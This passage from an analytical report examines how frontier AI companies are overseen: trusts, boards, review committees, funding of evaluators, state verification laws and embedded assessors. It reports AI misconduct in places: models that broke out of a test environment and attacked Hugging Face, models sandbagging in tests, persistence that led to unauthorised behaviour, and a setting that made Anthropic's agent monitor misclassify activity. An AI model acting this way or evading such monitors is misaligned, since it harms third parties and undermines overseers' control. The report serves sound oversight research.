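| Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | N | None, except where the law requires a vote |

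The founders vote their special share as a group, and any four of the seven can direct it, according to Wise (2026) in *Anthropic IPO Live*. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the share's votes divide in the same way as the public's if the founders cannot form a majority, and that the share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date.

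Anthropic justifies the trust by arguing that someone with no money at stake should have a say in how the company balances profit against the public interest. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements meant to keep the trustees from having any financial interest in the company. The trustees also choose their own successors by majority vote, so the chief executive cannot fill the trust with allies. The case for the founders' share rests instead on trust in particular people. The filing, quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), calls the seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". As evidence of restraint, the company cites its decision not to build image and video generators, which would have sold well, to keep its computing power for research and safety.

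The trust protects against outside investors. Zinner reports that Amazon owned 14.6% of the company's stock after the offering and Google 13.4%. Neither stake carries a general vote, so if either supplier wanted a hasty release, it could not vote out a cautious director. It could still use its contracts as leverage, although Zinner found no sign that any supplier had done so.

Protection against insiders is weaker. The trust must give the board's nominating committee advance notice of new trustees. Nasdaq's rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee because the trust controls most board seats, and the company has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Advance notice gives a founder the chance to object before the trustees decide, though not a veto. Trustees also serve one-year terms,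 which their fellow trustees can renew. This gives them less reason to please management than if management decided on renewal, but they still have reason to avoid being difficult.

Trustees can also move into management. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee, but his successors now know that such a job is possible. Bazerman and colleagues wanted to rule out this kind of incentive for auditors.

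A single vacancy can end a majority. The trust had four seats on the board before the share sale too, but one of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026. The trust had still not replaced him by 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the charter gave the chief executive the deciding vote in a tie. For about five months, then, the trust's nominees could not have outvoted the other directors if the board had split along those lines.

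The most disputed point is who can overrule the trust itself. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish it on terms Anthropic had not made clear. Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, saw such a power as a strength. A supermajority of investors could end the trust and remove its directors, and Fried expected this "kill switch" to keep the trustees from going too far, according to Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*. But loops could not find the switch in the company's charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

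These accounts all predate the October filing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads that document as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees side with them. If he is right, the people who can overrule the trust include the people whose work it is supposed to check. Requiring both groups to agree is still a safeguard, because staff who worry about safety could refuse to join the founders, and staff at AI companies have sometimes resisted their executives. But employees who hold valuable shares might side with the founders against a trust that wanted to delay a major product.

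Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The four trustees in office at the time of the filing were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist. They may be very hard for a company to pressure, but their ability to tell that a safety report was wrong would depend on their expertise and their advisers, not on their independence.

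### One set of directors on two OpenAI boards

OpenAI's nonprofit has more formal control than Anthropic's trust. The OpenAI Foundation appoints all of the company's directors, whereas the trust elects four of Anthropic's seven. But Gioino reports that nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board.

The overlap means that people oversee themselves. Suppose the company's board approves a launch and the model then causes serious harm. The Foundation ought to ask whether the company's directors supervised the launch properly and whether to replace them, but its members would mostly be judging themselves. The inquiry could be lenient even if everyone is honest, because people usually find their own past decisions reasonable.

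OpenAI argues that the nonprofit still controls the business and can hold it to its mission. Overlap between the Foundation's board and the company's has a practical advantage, because directors who attend the company's meetings know what management is planning. A Foundation with entirely separate directors might hear about a dangerous project months late. One important exception to the overlap is Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety committee and sits on its board but is only an observer on the company's board. State attorneys general have required the Foundation to attend to safety and security.

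Fried is unconvinced because, he told Gioino, the Foundation's directors are no more constrained than the ones who dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. He does not expect the current directors to do anything drastic soon, and Gioino notes that Altman selected them himself, but Fried worries about their successors over several decades. An investor may fear that those successors will act too freely, while a safety campaigner may fear that directors Altman selected will never act at all. Both have grounds for concern because the structure depends heavily on who the directors are.

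A partial remedy would be to appoint more Foundation directors who have no seat on the company board, and to let only those directors judge that board's conduct. They could have observer rights like Kolter's, so that most information would still reach them.

### Removal by vote, by reorganisation and by memo

Formal security of tenure did not protect OpenAI's directors in 2023. They used their right to dismiss Altman, reportedly in part over safety. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, the board reversed its decision, and the directors most concerned with safety lost their seats. Fried and Reiter treat Unilever's ice cream brand Ben & Jerry's as a warning, though events there moved more slowly. Its independent directors chose their own successors, and Unilever could not easily remove them. When they decided in 2021 to end sales by the brand's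 Israeli licensee, Unilever bypassed them by giving the licensee permanent rights, and it later spun off its whole ice cream business. Gioino reports Fried and Reiter's conclusion that the guardians in both companies achieved the opposite of what they wanted.

The two cases show that secure tenure protects a reviewer's position but not the result, which also depends on staff, customers and money. Tenure is still useful, because a reviewer who is hard to dismiss can put an objection on record, which is sometimes all she needs to do.

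A company can also weaken a reviewing team without dismissing anyone. The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team is partly about whether the company did this in July 2026. OpenAI and the *Financial Times* agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risk. Constantin adds that nobody appears to have lost a job. He also notes that the reported change came weeks after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the *Financial Times*, OpenAI described the change as streamlining before selling shares to the public.

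The main worry is that no single team now assesses all the risks together. Suppose three risk leads each find a 4% chance of serious harm in their own area, and each considers anything under 5% acceptable. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one serious harm is 1 minus 0.96 cubed, or about 11.5%. Each lead could approve the model even though nobody would accept the total risk. The head of safety, to whom OpenAI's risk leads report, could add up the risks if she has the time, staff and authority. The timing of the reorganisation looks bad, but it does not establish a motive, and a company might sensibly reorganise its safety work after a serious incident.

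Governments remove reviewers too. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022, investigated major hacking incidents much as crash investigators study aeroplane accidents. Its members were officials and private experts, some from technology companies. In 2024 it reported that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into government email accounts and called the company's security culture inadequate. It then began investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against telephone companies.

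On 20 January 2025, the day the administration changed, the department's acting secretary, Benjamine Huffman, immediately ended all memberships of its advisory committees. He wrote in a memo that he was doing so to eliminate the misuse of resources. The review board lost its members in the middle of the Salt Typhoon investigation. The memo also removed the members of the department's Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, which had advised since 2024 on the use of AI in power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure.

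Losing the cyber board was more serious for independent review than losing the AI board. The AI board's members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google's parent company and Nvidia, so it was better placed to gather the industry's views than to judge the industry. The cyber board had shown that it would criticise a powerful company by name. No company, including Microsoft, could dismiss its members, but a single official could, without finding any fault in their work. A government that wants a durable review board should probably give its members fixed terms in law, allow their removal only for stated causes, and let them finish investigations they have begun.

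### Four ways to pay for a review

A reviewer who cannot easily be removed still needs an income, and a board needs staff and computers. Each of the common ways of paying for these protects reviewers' judgement in some ways and leaves it open to influence in others.

| Who pays | Example | What helps independence | What can still bend judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company, for each review | An ordinary auditing or consulting contract | A fee fixed before the work starts | Hope of the next contract |
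| The company, through a trust | Meta's Oversight Board | The company cannot take back what it has paid in | The company decides whether to top up the trust |
| Several companies, through a pool | The AI Safety Fund, which pays for research | No one company controls the income | A shared interest in lenient reviews |
| Donors, or nobody | METR; volunteer panels | No fee from the company | Shortage of time, need for access, donors' own views |

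Direct fees create the clearest problem, and it is worse in AI than in accounting because there are few frontier developers. Suppose an assessor carries out ten reviews a year at $400,000 each, six of them for the same developer. A harsh report on that developer would put $2.4 million of the assessor's $4 million income at risk. Unlike an accounting firm with hundreds of clients, the assessor probably cannot afford to lose one. However, direct fees do pay for skilled people's full attention and make the company bear the cost of checking its own product.

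Meta funds its Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust, in which it placed $130 million in 2019 and to which it promised another $150 million in 2022. Trustees pay the board's costs and can remove members for breaking the code of conduct, but not for their decisions about content. This protects individual decisions well, since Meta cannot respond to an embarrassing one by stopping a member's salary. The board as an institution is less secure because Meta appoints the trustees and the board depends on Meta's willingness to contribute again when the money runs low. Members may therefore grow more cautious as renewal approaches. Regular contributions on a schedule that Meta could not change would reduce this effect.

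A pooled fund goes further by combining money from several companies. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together with charitable donors, announced the AI Safety Fund, with more than $10 million for outside research. The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini had suggested a similar idea in MIT Technology Review after Google's council collapsed. She proposed that companies set aside part of their profits for research on AI ethics and accountability, and that Google pay members of affected communities to review its products.

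The best evidence for pooled payment comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 plants, run with the state's environmental regulator. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less.

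The experiment changed several things together, so we cannot tell how much the pool alone achieved. Random assignment was probably essential, because an assessor still has a reason to please a developer that can ask for someone else next year, wherever the money comes from. The spot checks may be the hardest part to copy, because repeating months of work on an unreleased model is harder than measuring a chimney's smoke again. Even so, this field test with real auditors and clients supports the view that ordinary professionals report more honestly when the party under review does not choose or pay them.

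Reviewers who take no fee avoid the most obvious temptation but face other problems. METR has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. It relies on donors, and a developer that disliked its reports could decline to invite it back. Access can therefore influence an evaluator in much the same way as a fee. Volunteer panels have less time for the work. Meg Leta Jones, a professor at Georgetown University, remarked to MIT Technology Review that ethics boards are nobody's day job. Four unpaid meetings a year leave members little time to read a long technical report closely enough to find its flaws. Such terms also suit established professors with secure salaries better than a young engineer or a nurse from a hospital that uses the product.

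## Advice, veto and override

A reviewer with secure tenure and an independent income may still have no say in what the company does. A board's written powers are a poor guide to its influence, because a board with a veto may rarely know enough to use it.

### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision and depends on information. In their model, a principal (such as an owner) has the right to choose among several projects, and an agent (such as a manager) works for her. Each can try to find out what the projects are worth. If the principal finds out, she picks the one she likes best. If only the agent finds out, he recommends one and she accepts it, because their interests overlap and a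 blind choice could be disastrous for both. In that case the agent has real authority even though the principal keeps the formal right to decide.

A review board with a full veto is in the position of a principal, with management as its agent. Suppose the board has its own evidence on 20% of releases and follows management on the rest. Management then effectively decides 80 of every 100 releases. If a fully informed board would reject 10 of the 100, and this board's evidence is no more likely to cover those ten than the others, it will stop two of them on average and approve eight. More formal power would not help, since the board already has a veto, but evidence on twice as many releases would double the number it stops.

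In symbols, let E be the probability that the board learns enough to judge for itself, and e the probability that management does, with the two independent. Then:

- the board has real authority with probability E;
- management has it with probability (1 − E) × e;
- nobody knows enough to decide with probability (1 − E) × (1 − e).

In the example, E is 0.2 and e is 1, so the three probabilities are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.

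In the model, closer supervision also gives management less reason to investigate. If management values its own preferred project at b and would get nothing from a project the board chose, its reward for being informed is (1 − E) × b, which is 80% of b at E = 0.2 but only 30% at E = 0.7. Aghion and Tirole therefore conclude that a principal sometimes gains by giving her agent the right to decide. This conclusion applies less well to AI safety, because a developer has many other reasons to study its own AI model.

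The assumption that an uninformed board follows management is also doubtful when the danger is serious. Suppose a board with no evidence of its own thinks a recommended model has a 5% chance of being dangerous. If a safe release counts as a gain of 1, a dangerous one as a loss of L, and no release as 0, approval has an expected value of 0.95 − 0.05L, which is positive only if L is below 19. The board should therefore approve a chatbot that might sometimes be rude, but withhold approval from a model that might shut down hospitals until it sees more evidence. Its veto gives management a reason to supply that evidence.

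### Five powers and how a company can defeat them

| Power | Who can defeat it | What that costs |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The executive who receives it | Almost nothing if the advice is private |
| Advice that the company must answer in writing | The same executive | A record of her reasons, which may embarrass her later |
| Delay for a fixed period | Anyone willing to wait | Time and lost sales |
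| Veto with override | The body that holds the override, often the directors | Finding the necessary votes and taking responsibility for the result |
| Binding decision | A company willing to break a contract or the law, or whoever can change the rules | Damages, penalties or a public fight |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only advise, because OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets leadership approve or reject its recommendations. Requiring leadership to answer in writing would leave the decision with the same people, but it would make a careless refusal harder. An executive who privately thinks that a rival is about to launch and the risk is probably small may be less willing to sign a memo saying so.

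The value of a delay depends on what the board does with the time. A 30-day hold that brings no new tests only postpones the release. If the tests raise the board's chance of having its own evidence from 20% to 60%, it will on average recognise six of the ten bad releases instead of two, but someone still has to act on its findings.

For a veto with override, Schuett and colleagues suggest letting the company's directors overrule the review board if they reach the same voting majority, which makes a nearly united board harder to overrule than a divided one. If a review board of nine votes 7–2 against a release, a majority of 78%, a board of seven directors would need six votes to overrule it, because five would be only 71%. If the review board had split 5–4, four directors would be enough.

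A company can profit from defying even a binding decision. If a contract sets a penalty of $10 million and obeying the board would cost the company $50 million in sales, the company comes out $40 million ahead by breaking the contract. The penalty has to grow with the value of the release, or it will deter the company only when little money is at stake.

### Where the power comes from

The same veto can rest on management's goodwill, a charter, a contract, a settlement with a public authority or a statute. These bases differ in who can take the veto away and who can go to court to defend it.

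A company's own safety policy rests largely on goodwill. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August 2026 because its Preparedness Framework required it, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Later that month the company was rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. Not For Private Gain points out that the old text set no safeguards for models at the Critical level, so OpenAI had to devise them when it needed them. The new rules may well be better, but a review body whose powers come from such a document can lose them whenever the company revises it.

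A charter is harder to change if amending it requires the votes of people outside management. A contract offers stronger protection because another party can sue to enforce it. That helps only if the other party wants to sue, which is unlikely when the same people control both sides. A settlement gives a public authority the right to enforce the terms. Its officials do not depend on the company for their jobs, although a newly elected attorney general may have other priorities.

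A statute binds companies that would not commit voluntarily, but it may cover only part of what a company has promised. Under California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, OpenAI faces penalties if it doesn't follow its Frontier Governance Framework. According to Not For Private Gain, that framework omits the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging capability thresholds and safeguards, which is included in the older Preparedness Framework. If so, OpenAI's promise to use the group still rests on company policy.

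### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The committee began as an advisory body but gained the power to hold back releases within months. When OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024, Altman was one of the four directors who led it. The committee made recommendations to the full board. In September, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that it would become an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter, and the nonprofit's board set out the committee's authority in a resolution. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring, on conditions that preserved the committee's powers.

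The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the main terms:

- The committee can require safeguards, and can halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- A contract between the nonprofit and the company must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not the financial interests of shareholders.
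- The committee's chair may attend all meetings of the company's board and receives the information that the board receives.

The right to go beyond the thresholds is valuable because tests cover only the dangers that somebody anticipated. Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview Fortune carried, that the committee's concerns include chatbots that harm people's mental health. Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett said the deal envisioned a "pretty active role" for the committee, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). But OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what it counts as "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell which decisions need the committee's approval.

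On paper, OpenAI's executives cannot overrule the committee. The nonprofit's board, whose members mostly also sit on the company's board, is a greater threat to the committee's authority. The California agreement requires it to give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to that authority, but does not say the attorney general must approve the change. Delaware also gets advance notice of significant changes in governance, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Under the California agreement, however, the committee will keep its power to halt releases. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute. A nonprofit board that stripped the committee of its veto would therefore risk a lawsuit from the state, a much stronger deterrent than it would face if the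 veto were only a policy it could rewrite.

The committee has used its powers at least twice. When the agreements were announced, the campaigner Robert Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter provided some evidence in May 2026, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. According to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and its requests for more information before a final review had delayed a model "many other times". Kolter said there had been no pushback.

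When the committee requested more information, it withheld approval until it knew more, as an uninformed board facing a grave risk should. The lack of pushback is harder to interpret, because management may respect the committee, or the committee may have asked only for delays that management could easily accept. OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee held back, for how long or why, which would help to settle this.

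It is unclear whether the committee influenced the best-known recent delay. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of security concerns that its researchers had raised, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces new safety pressures* (2026). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. The report does not mention the committee. Committee members may have objected in private, or management may have expected them to object, but the public evidence shows only that OpenAI's own staff could get a release delayed.

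The committee's real authority depends on its access to information, which looks weak. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff. The California agreement offers a remedy. It requires the company to give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board has the final word if the two disagree. Using that clause to hire a few full-time analysts might strengthen the committee more than any expansion of its veto.

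A power to halt releases can also take effect too late. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during testing, before anyone had a release to approve. Staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that it did not need to be stopped. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. The committee's remit covers development as well as deployment, so it might have been able to intervene if it had known. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation of the attack, and California's attorney general has begun a separate one, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the company's first year under the agreements.

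### Meta's binding decisions

Meta's Oversight Board has stronger power over a much smaller matter. If the board decides that Meta should not have removed a post from Facebook or Instagram, Meta has agreed to be bound by that decision. A committee of the board sets the criteria for choosing cases, so Meta cannot simply keep awkward ones away from it.

The board's advice on Meta's policies is not binding. Suppose a rule against violent images has led Meta to remove 100,000 posts, including news photographs from a war. If the board hears a case about one of those photographs, it can order Meta to restore it, but Meta decides whether to change the rule. The board's power over posts also does not extend to AI models. The board could rule on a post that a chatbot wrote, while a Meta executive decided whether to release the chatbot.

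The narrow scope probably helps explain why Meta accepted the arrangement. Restoring one post costs the company almost nothing, while holding back a major model could cost it a great deal. Schuett and colleagues expected many companies to resist a board with binding powers because it would reduce the companies' own power. Meta's board shows that a company can bind itself by contract to outsiders' judgements, but not that any company would do so for a decision its revenue depends on.

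### State laws on outside verification

Three American states passed laws in 2026 that give outside verification a legal basis. Two of the laws use the term independent verification organisation (IVO) for an expert body that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems against stated criteria. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) summarises the three laws, which place duties on different people.

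| Law | What it does | Must a developer undergo a check? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (September) | Lets organisations earn IVO status from a state agency by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. Would-be IVOs need that status by 2028 | No. Developers, deployers and operators may choose whether to use one |
| Illinois SB 315 (July) | Requires yearly independent audits concerning catastrophic risk, starting in 2028 | Yes, if it is a large frontier developer |
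| Connecticut HB 5222 (May) | Starts a pilot in which the state can select up to five IVOs to assess systems against its risk standards | Kalkar and colleagues report no such duty |

California's law regulates verifiers but not developers. It might still affect developers indirectly, for example if hospitals or insurers started requiring a designated verifier's report. But a company that expected a bad report could decline to commission one.

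Of the three laws, only Illinois's clearly takes this choice away from developers, and it covers only the largest ones. It requires them to undergo an audit but not to pass it, so the consequences of an unfavourable audit will depend on how regulators, courts and customers respond.

A yearly audit is also poorly matched to the pace of AI development. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version and use that the verifier examined, and that checks should continue after deployment. If a developer replaces its main model every two months, an audit of the January model provides little information about the model in use in November. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require large developers to be assessed every six months by verifiers licensed through the Commerce Department. Audits would then be more frequent, but a developer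 could still replace its model between them.

### Is a board without a veto worthless?

Critics of advisory boards argue that a board is useful only if it changes what the company does, and that a company that can ignore its board will do what it would have done anyway.

A company that can ignore advice may still have good reasons to take it, so the second step does not follow. The most common reason is probably that management did not know about the problem. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the chief executive then has formal authority and the advisers have real authority. If she studies 30% of releases closely and a trusted board has good evidence on 90%, the board effectively decides 63% of them (0.7 × 0.9). The board with a veto and its own evidence on only 20% of releases had much less influence.

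This holds only while the executive and the board want roughly the same thing. In the earlier example, 10 of 100 releases deserve rejection. Suppose management has overlooked the danger in six of the ten, and knows about it in the other four but wants to go ahead. An advisory board with evidence on 90% of releases would stop about 5.4 of the ten, if management acts on every danger it had missed. A veto board with the same evidence would stop nine, and one with evidence on only 20% would stop two. The advisory board therefore stops more of the ten than the veto board with little evidence, but only a veto reliably stops the four releases that management knowingly wants to risk, which could easily be the most dangerous.

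Advisers can put some pressure on management even then. Schuett and colleagues list publishing the board's decision, resigning, and action by employees or shareholders as sources of pressure. The GPT-6.1 Astra delay suggests that staff concerns can be enough, though OpenAI was already under heavy public scrutiny and had paused training of its most advanced models the week before. The same warning might have had less effect without that scrutiny. Axon's board, by contrast, could not stop the company from announcing its drones.

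A veto also has drawbacks. The board may block a safe and useful product, and an engineer may hesitate to share a half-formed worry with people who could cancel her project. Companies may refuse to create a board with this power, or fill it with people unlikely to object. A veto still seems justified for catastrophic risks, because without it the company would make the final decision in the very cases where its interests and the public's differ most. For lesser risks, a board with good evidence, a right to a written answer and the power to impose a delay of a few weeks could achieve much of what a veto would, and more companies might agree to it.

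## What reviewers may see and publish

A review body's judgement is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. Suppose one model in ten has a serious hidden fault. If a reviewer's tests catch 40% of such faults and she finds nothing, the chance that the model is faulty falls from 10% to about 6%. If her tests catch 90%, it falls to about 1%. If the fault shows up only in logs that she may not open, it stays at 10%, however skilled she is. People who read "no problems found" cannot tell these reviews apart unless they know what she saw.

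### Models, documents, staff and incidents

Most outside evaluators have had access only to the model, usually by sending it requests and reading its answers. This is enough to find dangerous abilities that appear under ordinary tests, such as writing working attack code. Testing a version without safeguards shows how much harm the model could do if the safeguards failed. According to OpenAI, assessors who read the raw chain of thought have also caught models sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming in a test.

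A test can be right about one model and still mislead people about the company. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call this an abstraction error. For example, a reviewer might examine a well-behaved public product while the company's engineers use a riskier model with wider permissions. Or the company might relax a filter a week after the test, so the system in use is no longer the one the reviewer examined.

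Access to documents helps reviewers catch gaps between what a company announces and what it knows or does. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and said that exceeding two seemed plausible. No test of the model could have exposed this difference, but METR read both versions. It calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

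Staff know things that nobody wrote down, such as which approval step people skip when a launch is late, and they can correct a reviewer's misunderstandings. When METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face, they had to ask how the company had assembled the data they were reading, and then requested a fuller set of transcripts.

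Records of past incidents show which safeguards failed in practice, including failures that no test designer had anticipated. These records are hard to use without the other kinds of access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investigators at OpenAI could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. The investigators also had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

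Some faults are visible only in a company's live systems. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR found that changing one setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, which made that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Charnock and colleagues treat this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer, meaning one in which outside evaluators work within the company's premises and systems under agreed terms.

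### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

The Hugging Face attack made embedding evaluators more urgent because a check of the finished model could not have caught it, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out. Anthropic pledged to host embedded evaluators, and then on 12 September 2026 Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November.

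| Assessor | What it examines | Access and output |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with selected unreleased models and training records; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run; METR sets its own priorities within it |
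| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks with a handful of models, past transcripts and safety case documents; one public report |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published as the work progresses |

Goodfire's role is the least like an independent review. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks it looks a lot like contract work, though he welcomes the help. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to a second METR assessment, which would test its monitoring.

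Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms Transluce accepted. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable for people who will read a company's secrets, but the same power would let a company keep out a known critic.

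Transluce can ask for more access during the six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If they disagree, Transluce first raises the matter with its contact at OpenAI, and can then appeal to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee. It can also take concerns directly to the committee. This gives the committee's part-time directors an informed source outside management, which they have lacked.

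The rules on unreleased models are tighter. Transluce may study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish any results about that model. If it found that a released model deceived its users in 1% of tests and an internal one did so in 20%, the public report could include only the 1% figure. The committee would receive both figures, because Transluce will give it the complete findings.

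Apollo's terms on conversations with staff are the most unusual. It can publish something an employee told it only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a weekend. If Apollo can confirm this from the logs, it can publish it. If the logs are missing, it has to ask OpenAI for a statement. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. These terms protect OpenAI against gossip and misunderstanding, but they also give it some control over the publication of facts that only its employees know.

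### Promise and delivery

These terms are a clear improvement on OpenAI's earlier practice. According to contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025, assessors needed the company's written approval before publishing anything. The contract's own terms were also confidential, so an assessor could not freely tell readers what restrictions it had worked under. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such conditions publicly as an essential part of the new agreement.

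The conditions fall short of what Altman promised in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow in scope and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on Apollo's pre-approved list approaches its team, Apollo has to bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. According to Mowshowitz, former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

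OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at the company, said assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI presents the program as fulfilling the White House Accord, under which companies agreed to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but notes that the company did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

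The lack of standards is a fair reason to begin with a pilot, and OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow theirs with a fuller assessment in early 2027. But it does not explain why the assessor must notify the company before hearing out an employee who makes contact first. An engineer worried about her manager's project is unlikely to come forward under that rule, even though she is the person most likely to know what the assessor should have asked for.

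Anthropic has come closer to meeting its own pledge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access, and that SecureBio and Accenture were also working as evaluators. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and model architecture details. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

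The arrangement has already produced unwelcome findings. METR's team, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

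IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports that critics of Anthropic's plan still see a conflict of interest, because the company invites its own examiners, and that they want stronger government oversight. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison supports the critics as much as the company, since a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

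### How much confidence a review can support

Readers told that "independent experts assessed the model" need a way to tell whether that meant a three-week test or a year of inspection. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | What reviewers do | What they can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
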